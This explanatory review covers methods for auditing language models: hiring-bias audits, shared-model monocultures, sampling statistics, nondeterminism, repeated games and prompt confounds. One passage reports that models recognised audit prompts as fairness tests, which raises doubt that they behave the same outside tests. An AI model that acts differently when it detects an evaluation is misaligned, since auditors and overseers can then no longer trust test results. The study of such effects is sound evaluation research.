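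Gaebler and colleagues wrote each application in eight versions, covering four races and two genders, and gave them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. Separately, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time, so the models could infer race and gender from the applications.

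The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), hypothesizes that the gaps come from fine-tuning, also called post-training, because developers use it partly to correct biases. The ratings alone can't confirm this.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a much larger audit, found a gap in the other direction, but only in its oldest model, GPT-3.5. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, based on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5 accepted only the application with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. Kline, Rose and Walters, whose study of 108 large American companies supplied the design, had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points for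 Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the newer models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 favoured men.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence about the older generation is thin, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 rated minority applicants higher than White ones. They may have used a different version of the model, and their task was different: the model read a long application and summarised it before giving a score. Both results can be right, but then the direction of GPT-3.5's bias depends on something other than its age.

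How a model treats cases can depend on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated simple tests from earlier research and also found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Then they kept the instruction but added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants over White ones, by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

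Across all of Karvonen and Marks's tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it. This result counts against that explanation, and they obtained it without looking inside the models.

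The direction is less consistent in other work. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements. Inclusive wording led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, but wording about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage.

In one of the newest audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients waiting for treatment. Depending on the request, they rated a single case, gave a yes or no, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would pass the usual 5%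 threshold by chance.

A null result like this could mean that names don't affect the models' outputs or that the audit was too weak to detect an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by planting artificial disparities in the rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50, but it could not reliably detect the smallest disparities. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point, which rules out gaps of 6 to 9 points under the same conditions. But their prompts were short and plain, and Karvonen and Marks also found very little difference between names under such prompts, so the two studies don't really conflict.

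Candidates listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models treat race specially. When the models were asked in a separate session what such a request was for, their answers usually described a test of fairness or bias. This is reason to doubt that they behave the same way when a request doesn't look like a test.

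Vohra and Ravikiran also report a near-mistake. When they reworded the instructions for some of the requests, they found an apparent racial difference of 0.32 points. But the two groups' names were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Even if an audit convincingly shows that names have no effect, a model may still respond to other clues about an applicant's background. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it scores an application. It would pass any audit that varied only names, but it could still respond to the clues that remain. Such clues are common. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs written so that the applicants' listed languages did not reveal their backgrounds. The models could still infer those backgrounds from the prose about three-quarters of the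 time.

### One model deciding many cases

The gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found is an average over more than a thousand employers. About 8.4% of them favoured the White names, 3.5% favoured the African American names, and most called nobody back. Each employer received at most four CVs, which is too few to show much about any particular employer, but the average describes employers of that kind in those two cities.

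An audit of a language model usually has the opposite strengths. It can give very precise results about one model while revealing little about others. The 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave to Llama 3.1 8B are evidence about that model, but a larger model from the same family showed no clear racial gap.

In practice, though, one model may decide far more cases than any person could. A biased recruiter affects the people who apply to one firm, while other firms have different recruiters. If two firms use the same model with the same prompt, any bias in its decisions can affect an applicant at both.

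*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which are not language models and score people on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, rejections at the 108 companies looked independent.

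Bommasani and colleagues suggest that shared algorithms explain the contrast. They may be right, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The older study used fictitious CVs designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working independently would agree about some of them.

Using different language models doesn't solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models score CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each of the 20 firms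 used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement presumably reflects good judgement, since several models can correctly give the same weak CV a low score. But the models also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, and this tendency was stronger among the more accurate models.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked at where the agreement between models comes from. They had ten models with public weights choose between two candidates for a job, testing each model before and after post-training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from models agreeing about qualifications, because after post-training their choices also followed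 the match between the CV and the job more closely.

Post-training also made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and the average drop across all ten was 3.6 points. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. An auditor who tested only one of these models could have found its age gap but could not have learned that most of the others had one too.

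*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing an algorithm leaves more people without jobs. Suppose every firm ranks the candidates identically and hires the best one still available. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until the jobs are filled. Someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, so as many people end up employed as if the firms had disagreed, though they may be different people. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different algorithms are to all be biased against it, but the paper points out that many different algorithms can also shut a group out in other ways. This argument is about who gets a job, while the simulation by Kim and colleagues counted interviews, so both could be right.

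A shared model also doesn't necessarily make the same error at every firm. If a careers page or the wording of a job advertisement can create a gap or change its direction, two firms using the model may treat the same applicant differently. The error is most likely to repeat when firms buy the same screening product and leave its instructions unchanged.

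## What does asking a model the same question many times measure?

An audit that sends each CV once under each name can't show whether the model would give the same verdict a second time. The auditor can test this by sending the same prompt in a fresh session, rewording the prompt, or running another trial in the same session. Psychologists repeat questions in all three ways too, but a person's memory carries over from one repetition to the next, so people's answers vary for different reasons than a model's.

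| How the question is repeated | Why a person's answers vary | Why a model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, fresh session | Mood, attention and whatever has happened since, with some memory of the earlier answer | The random draw of tokens, small differences in the servers' arithmetic, and any change the company has made |
| Reworded prompt | How the person reads the new wording, again with some memory of the old one | How the probabilities shift with the wording, plus the random draw |
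| Next trial in the same session | Learning, fatigue, boredom and momentary noise | The earlier text, which is now part of the context, plus the random draw |

Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation is the questionnaire's test-retest reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire. The tests are weeks apart because people need time to forget their first answers, and because a trait should not change from week to week.

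A model in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier answers, so two runs a minute apart test its consistency as well as two runs eight weeks apart. The longer wait only adds a test of whether the company has changed its service. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) accordingly separates test-retest reliability from stability across settings and model versions, which has no parallel in classical work on human tests.

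### What a thousand answers estimate

Suppose an observer offers a model a choice between a certain $50 and an even chance of $100. The observer sends the same prompt in 1,000 fresh sessions at temperature 1, and the model takes the gamble 500 times. Each answer is an independent draw with the same probability p, so the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p)/1,000) = √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016.

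The 1,000 answers give the observer an estimate of p to within about three percentage points, but only for this model, prompt and settings. If the answer is a single token and the company reveals token probabilities, one request would have given p exactly. This shortcut doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers.

If 1,000 people each answer once and 500 take the gamble, perhaps half of them always gamble and half never do, or perhaps each of them is undecided. A single round of answers can't distinguish these cases. But each person has a separate upbringing, bank balance and history of winning and losing, and if the people are a random sample, the share who gamble is evidence about the population they came from. The model's 1,000 answers all come from the same weights, so if training left it with an unusual response to round numbers, that affects every answer.

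### One subject, many or neither

Researchers have taken different positions on whether a model asked the same question many times is one subject or many. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3 as one participant but left open whether it should count as many. The case for counting it as one is that every answer comes from the same weights and training.

Some studies treat each model as if it were many subjects. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) created 40 "agents" from each of three models by giving each copy a real person's age, gender, race and field of study. A model trained on the work of millions of authors might be able to answer as many different people would, but its answers may not vary independently, as different people's do. Lin cites an experiment by Aher and colleagues in which simulated crowds did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the finding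 that the average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth because their errors partly cancel. The simulated crowds failed to reproduce it because their errors were not independent.

Lin concludes that a model is neither an individual whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of people who vary independently. Answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's distribution, so they can be used to estimate that distribution. But they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, so a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions as 1,000 participants will get confidence intervals that are much too narrow for any claim about a wider group.

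van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, approaches the matter from brain research, where responses to an identical stimulus differ from trial to trial. A model with fixed weights computes the same function each time, so it has no such variability of its own, and the experimenter has to put the variation into the stimuli. In van Rooyen's design, which looks at internal activations, texts give clues about an unnamed concept, and the thing to count is the concept. This is compatible with a chatbot's varied replies, since the variation there comes mostly from the software that draws the tokens.

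"Neither" is the most useful of these answers because the researcher then has to specify what a conclusion is about. Lin distinguishes three units that studies often confuse. The unit of observation is one response to one item in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and averages the runs, each response is an observation and the model is the unit of analysis.

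What to count therefore depends on the claim:

- "With this exact prompt, the model approves this file 70% of the time." Count sessions.
- "The model approves this file about 70% of the time, however one words the request." Count wordings.
- "Language models tend to approve files like this." Count models.

Treating many responses as if they were many wordings or models is pseudoreplication. For example, the 40,726 requests in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit involved only five models. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to describe those models and not to generalise to others.

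Lin points out that a model answering 40 prompts in one session provides 40 observations from one session, just as a person reading 40 sentences in a psycholinguistic experiment provides 40 observations from one participant. The model's answers share a conversation, so a chance event early on can affect all the later ones.

### Why more samples may not help

The effect of counting the wrong thing is easy to calculate. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the model takes the gamble across all reasonable wordings of the question. The model gambles with probability pⱼ under wording j, and these probabilities have mean μ and variance τ² across wordings. The observer picks k wordings at random and samples each one m times, in fresh sessions.

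The average of the m answers to one wording can miss μ for two reasons. The wording's own rate may be above or below μ, which contributes a variance of τ². And m answers only estimate that rate, which contributes pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/m. Since the average of pⱼ² across wordings is μ² + τ², the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is

σ² = μ(1 − μ) − τ².

So the average for one randomly chosen wording has variance τ² + σ²/m. The k wordings are independent of one another, so averaging over them divides this by k:

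Var(mean) = τ²/k + σ²/(km).

The total number of answers, km, appears only in the second term. The first term shrinks only when the observer adds wordings.

Take a mean rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings. Then τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The naive formula, which treats all the answers as independent, gives √(0.25/1,000) for any design with 1,000 answers:

| Design | Actual standard error | Naive standard error |
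|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 samples | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 50 wordings, 20 samples each | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 sample each | 0.016 | 0.016 |

An observer who uses only one wording would report a margin of error of about 3 points, but the true margin is about 39. A million samples of that wording would still leave the standard error at 0.20.

Survey statisticians express this as a design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) apply to a test of language models' cultural values in *GYROval*. The design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Here the clusters are wordings and ρ is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, so 1,000 answers to one wording have a design effect of about 161 and are equivalent to about six independent answers. Spread evenly over 50 wordings, 1,000 answers are equivalent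 to about 250.

Without knowing any of these variances in advance, the observer can average the 20 answers to each wording and treat the 50 averages as the data. Their standard deviation will be about 0.225, so the standard error is 0.225/√50, or 0.032, as in the table. Lin recommends this kind of averaging when the variation within each cluster is only a nuisance.

The naive figure is correct for a claim about one wording. A bank that sends every file to a model with the same instructions, for example, may care only about those instructions. For broader claims, a harder problem is that nobody has a list of all reasonable wordings to sample from. Fifty paraphrases by one person will probably resemble one another more than fifty questions from fifty customers would. If so, even 0.032 is too optimistic.

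How much wording matters depends on the task. Small changes can reverse some answers, but in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording made very little difference in some tasks. In one, three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using five wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination (50,760 calls). Wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, while disagreements between the models over particular responses accounted for 44%. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance and differences between the questions accounted for 43%.

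Identical repeats were a poor use of money in both tasks. For the safety task, Messing calculated that using three wordings and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats would cost about 13 times as much and cut the error by only another 3%. When models rated political ideology, 95% intervals that ignored wording and the choice of model contained the true value in only 49% of simulations.

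### Repeating at temperature zero

Some researchers set the temperature to zero so that they only have to ask once. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small models pick the best of five answers to a question and repeated each judgement 100 times. Their reliability score, which reaches 1 when the repeats agree perfectly, was always 1 at temperature zero and ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at higher temperatures. They call the perfect score "fixed randomness" because every repeat returns the same draw.

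Setting the temperature to zero can even make an estimate worse. Suppose half the wordings in the gambling example have a rate of 0.3 and the other half a rate of 0.7, which gives the same mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.2. If the answer is a single token, then at temperature zero the model never gambles under the first half of the wordings and always gambles under the second half. The variation within each wording disappears, but the standard deviation between wordings rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With 50 wordings, the standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.071, and repeating the questions won't lower it. Didenko and colleagues quote a general warning about this from a statistical paper by Miller.

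Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Companies run many customers' requests through the same chips in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. Didenko and colleagues report a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. With software that removes the effect of batch size, all 1,000 were the same.

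### A preregistered test of repeatability

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, meant to study whether a model can tell from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the answer will be right. They preregistered the project, fixing their methods and pass marks before collecting the data. They required the observing model to give nearly the same readings when asked again. The model failed this requirement twice, so they never got to the original question and published the failure instead.

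In the first attempt, the model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated some of the requests during the same run, the estimates typically changed by only 0.007. But the new ranking of the four solutions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the earlier one, below the 0.90 needed to pass. This was mainly because the solutions usually didn't differ in correctness. In about 84% of the problems, all four were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth. Human judges would also rank equally good candidates inconsistently, so this failure was due more to the task than to the model.

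In the second attempt, a model ranked ten candidates at temperature zero. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests, then sent the same 100 again at least 24 hours later. The full ranking was unchanged for 78 of them, short of the pass mark of 99. Most of the changes were small. The top choice was the same 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. Because the measure was preregistered, Zhu and Zhang could not choose a more favorable one after seeing the results and call the model almost perfectly stable.

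To test whether something had changed overnight, the researchers sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days agreed 80.0% of the time. Over five more days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Waiting overnight made almost no difference, so the disagreement was already present within a single afternoon. Typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across services from four companies. One company included an identifier in each response for the version it was running. That identifier never changed, yet the rankings agreed only 88% of the time.

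Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to remove the effect of batch size. Among valid rankings, agreement was 98.7% when the server was otherwise idle and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy traffic can therefore produce about as much disagreement as they saw on commercial services, though they don't claim to have shown that it is the cause there.

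They made 52,988 request attempts across the two campaigns, but they say that this figure is not a sample size, because the evidence for the two failures comes from 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests. Their task was also close to a worst case, since a ranking of ten changes if any two neighbours swap places. A yes-or-no loan verdict should be much steadier, except on files where the two answers are nearly tied. An auditor can find those files by sending every file to the model several times. Averaging can also make rankings steadier. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, two rankings that each combined five repeats agreed 98% of the time.

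### When the subject changes or disappears

All of that instability occurred without any announced change of model. Companies also replace the model behind a name, sometimes without saying so. Lin cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed substantially differently on several tasks. Names that include a date are safer. Zhu and Zhang found that these kept pointing to the same version, and they recommend recording the version name returned with every response.

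An update may leave some of a model's behavior unchanged. Lin also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable over about four months and two versions, though researchers could learn this only by retesting.

Many models eventually become impossible to retest because companies retire them. Cheng (2024), in *Toward Robust Reproducibility in LLM Annotation*, raises this as a problem for researchers who use models to label text. It is worse for researchers who study the models themselves. A psychologist whose participants move away can recruit similar people, but nobody outside the company can test a closed model once it is withdrawn. Models with published weights can still be tested as long as someone keeps a copy.

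### Models vary less than people

Repeated decisions also show how much a subject's behaviour varies, and several models have varied much less than people. Feng and colleagues had their 40 agents per model act as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round, the seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item would not sell. The highest bidder then paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was greater. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had played the same game:

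| | Average profit | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 |

People and GPT-4o earned almost the same profits, although people's prices varied far more. Feng and colleagues also measured variety by entropy, which is high when a subject uses many prices about equally often. By this measure, people's prices were as varied as an even spread over about 34 different prices, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o. Giving each agent a different person's profile did not come close to reproducing the differences between real people. Showing the agents part of a real person's record narrowed the gap but did not close it.

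Feng and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The results correlated above 0.99, and changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, so further runs would have added almost no information in this task.

Some newer models also show little variety, even when they are supposed to vary their answers, but this depends on the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models had to choose at random. In one test, Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly when the prompt was in English but gave the same answer every time when it was in Chinese. A researcher who tested it in only one language would have reached a different conclusion depending on which language they used. This fits Lin's remark that models are more rigid than people when nothing changes and more sensitive to changes that shouldn't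 matter.

Low variability can also make small effects look large. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the responses to put different studies on a common scale. If an instruction raised the reserve price by 2 for both the people in the auction and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the effect would be 0.09 standard deviations for the people and 0.26 for the model. Comparisons of models with people should therefore also report effects in the original units.

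### Successive trials

Each auction round ended with feedback, so a person playing could learn from one round to the next. Psychologists use such tasks to study how people respond to experience. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it appears to learn has to come from the record of earlier rounds in its context.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games. Each round, the software sent the model the rules and a list of what both players had done so far, and asked for the next move. The tenth move is thus an answer to a longer prompt, and an experimenter could get a tenth move just as easily by making up the first nine rounds.

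In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 8 points, and if both defect, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating. Against an opponent programmed to defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one, it defected in all nine remaining rounds. Changing the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story made little difference.

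Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it earned GPT-4 90 points, and going back to cooperation would have earned it 72. When both players know which round is the last, a selfish player's best strategy under standard game theory is to defect in every round. We therefore can't tell from this game whether GPT-4 was holding a grudge or maximizing its score. GPT-4 did cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People also return to cooperation when experimenters tell them this.

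A second game, the battle of the sexes, is more revealing because GPT-4 lost points by not taking turns. Two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't, neither gets anything. People often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues programmed an opponent to alternate, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. The players matched in five of the ten rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points. Alternating with the opponent would have given it 85.

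When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round, and from the third when predicting a game between two other players. GPT-4 could therefore use the earlier rounds to predict moves, even though it had ignored them when choosing its own. When the researchers had it make a prediction before choosing, it began to alternate from the fifth round. In a further experiment with 195 people, those who played against this version matched more often and scored higher. So a series of moves shows what a model does with the record under a particular instruction, but the model may be able to do more with it.

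*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) used longer runs. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each made 100 choices between two options. They didn't know the odds, but they saw the results of both options after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People still chose the risky option 71% of the time, and the models 74% to 90%.

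In another task, the signs were reversed. The risky option usually lost 1 point but sometimes gained 10, and its average was slightly above zero. People chose the risky option 28% of the time, and the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time. In both tasks, people and models chose as if they gave the rare event too little weight, a well-known bias when people learn from experience.

The order of the choices, however, differed between models and people. Consider a player who always picks whichever option gave more points in the previous round. The risky option gives more points in 90% of rounds in the first task and 10% in the second, so this player will choose it at about those rates and appear to neglect rare events. This rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average, depending on the model and on how it received its history, but only 67% of people's. After a rare loss of 10 points,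 the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to choosing it as before. People reacted less at first. Three rounds later, they chose as if they had almost forgotten the rare event, but its influence then gradually grew again, as if they thought another one was becoming due.

In the second task, GPT-4o mini followed a different rule when it played as a running conversation. It mostly kept an option that had just paid something and switched otherwise. Since the safe option never paid anything and the risky one usually lost, the model went back and forth between them and so chose the risky option 49% of the time. An average near 50% would normally suggest that a subject was indifferent or choosing at random.

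Horowitz and Plonsky also varied how the models received their history. The models either played in a running conversation or got a full list of past choices and payoffs in every prompt, with much the same information in both formats. In a task where one option was never worse than the other and often better, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the better option 96% of the time with the list and 67% of the time in the conversation. People, who had only their memories, chose it 91% of the time. A researcher who used only one format could have concluded that the model learns better than people, or much worse, depending on the format.

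The earlier text can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model answers a whole personality questionnaire in one session, each answer becomes part of the context for the next. As Lin points out, the first answer may depend on incidental wording, and later ones may agree with it only because the model tends to continue a text coherently. In a very long session, the model can instead contradict answers it gave near the start. To test how much the answers depend on one another, a researcher can ask each question in a separate session and see whether the pattern remains.

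## Does changing one detail of a prompt test only that detail?

An auditor adds the sentence "The applicant's shop has moved to a busier street" to a set of loan files, and the model approves more of the loans. Nothing else in the prompts has changed and every request starts a fresh session, so if the auditor has sent enough requests to rule out chance, the sentence caused the increase. Experimenters who work with people can rarely be so sure. But the auditor wanted to know whether the model takes a shop's location into account, and the sentence may have raised approvals for another reason. It also made each file longer, and it may have suggested that the owner is ambitious or can afford a higher rent.

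An experimenter controls the exact text of a prompt but usually wants to draw a conclusion about something the text represents. Changing the text must therefore change that thing and nothing else that affects the answer. In Lin's example, an experimenter might study social pressure by beginning a prompt with "Everyone agrees that". This may fail the first requirement, because the model may write the way people write when they conform without experiencing anything like the pressure that makes people conform.

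### Relabelled and reordered options

Wording affects people's choices too. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of people saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain outcome. The order of the options can also affect choices, so experimenters counterbalance it by putting each option first half the time. But few psychologists would expect people to reverse a moral judgement because the options had new labels.

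Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models often did. They built on a study in which Takemoto gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on public opinion about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and one of two groups must die. The groups may differ in size, age, or whether they are people or pets. The model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2".

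Oh and Demberg gave 50,000 dilemmas to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and found virtually the same preferences as Takemoto had. When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks the same label can wrongly appear to prefer one outcome over another. Oh and Demberg traced this problem to the program that generated the dilemmas. In choices between people and pets, "Case 1" spared the pets about three-quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets, and one that always picked the second option would seem to prefer people.

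Counterbalancing keeps a position effect from looking like a preference. Suppose a model spares the people with probability ½ + θ + δ when that option comes first, and ½ + θ − δ when it comes second. The average is ½ + θ, so the position effect, δ, cancels out and leaves the preference, θ. But counterbalancing can't recover a preference that a very strong position effect hides. If the model always picks the second option, the two probabilities are 0 and 1, and the average is ½ whatever the model might otherwise have preferred. One version of OLMo, another model in the study, came close to this by choosing "Case 2" in 99% of the dilemmas.

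After balancing the dilemmas, Oh and Demberg gave them to four models in 16 formulations, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and small points of phrasing:

| Model | Answers changed by using (A) and (B) | Answers changed by swapping the scenarios | Same answer in all 16 formulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
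| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

Some of these changes must be noise. The temperature was 0.6, so even an identical prompt could have produced a different answer, and a model that chose at random would change half its answers. But noise can't explain why Llama 2 changed 97% of its valid answers under one formulation. That happened because it had mostly chosen "Case 1" before and now always chose "(B)".

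Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the ability to reason morally in dilemmas. The models could follow the instructions, since they were highly accurate under all the wordings when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. But the results also fit a weaker conclusion, that the models had no firm preference in most of the dilemmas, so small changes to the prompt changed their choices. The largest model was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving people rather than pets, choices that people also tend to favour.

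All these models date from 2023 and 2024. In Messing's more recent tests, wording mattered very little in some tasks, so an experimenter has to measure the effect of wording for each model and task.

### One changed detail can imply others

Rewording a prompt does not help when the changed detail carries information about the rest of the situation. Gui and Toubia (2023) show this with grocery prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They priced each of 40 products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times whether it would buy the product, and they put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, but the model bought more at first and then less, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

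To understand the result, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. As the price in the prompt rose, the model filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. It also gave the product a later expiry date.

In everyday data, some of these links are real. A shop that charges a lot for one brand of cola probably charges a lot for the others. But an experimenter who changes one price wants to know what happens when everything else stays the same. Statisticians write the two quantities as

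P(buy | price = $8) and P(buy | do(price = $8)).

The first is how often customers buy when the price happens to be $8, which may occur mostly in expensive shops. The second is how often they buy when somebody sets the price to $8 regardless of the shop.

Suppose a customer's inclination to buy is −βp + γc, where p is the product's price and c is the competitor's. With c fixed, each extra dollar on p lowers the inclination by β. If the model treats c as rising by λ dollars for each extra dollar on p, the inclination changes by −β + γλ. With β = γ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the experimenter would see only a fifth of the true effect. If γλ were larger than β, higher prices would seem to attract customers.

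People also read more into a detail than the experimenter intended, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to check whether employers were taking names as a sign of social class. But a real shopper comes to the experiment with an income, a usual shop and a memory of last week's prices, and random assignment makes these independent of the price shown. The model has to make up these details for a simulated shopper, and it does so with the price already in its context, so changing the price may change them too.

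Stating the missing facts in the prompt can make the simulation more accurate, but it can also introduce new errors. Adding demographic details brought the model's results closer to the human ones. But when Gui and Toubia also stated a fixed price for the competitor in the Coca-Cola prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if, and only if, it cost no more than the competitor. Mentioning that price gave it far too much influence, since real shoppers often don't check the other price and also care about other things. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of facts describing each real consumer from 14 to 30, and the model's error fell at first, then rose.

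Gui and Toubia argue that better models won't solve the problem:

1. The same prompt can stand for two questions: what a customer does when the price happens to be $8, and what a customer does when an experimenter sets it to $8.
2. The two questions have different correct answers.
3. A model that receives the same text for both will answer both in the same way.
4. Therefore, if it answers one correctly, it gets the other wrong.

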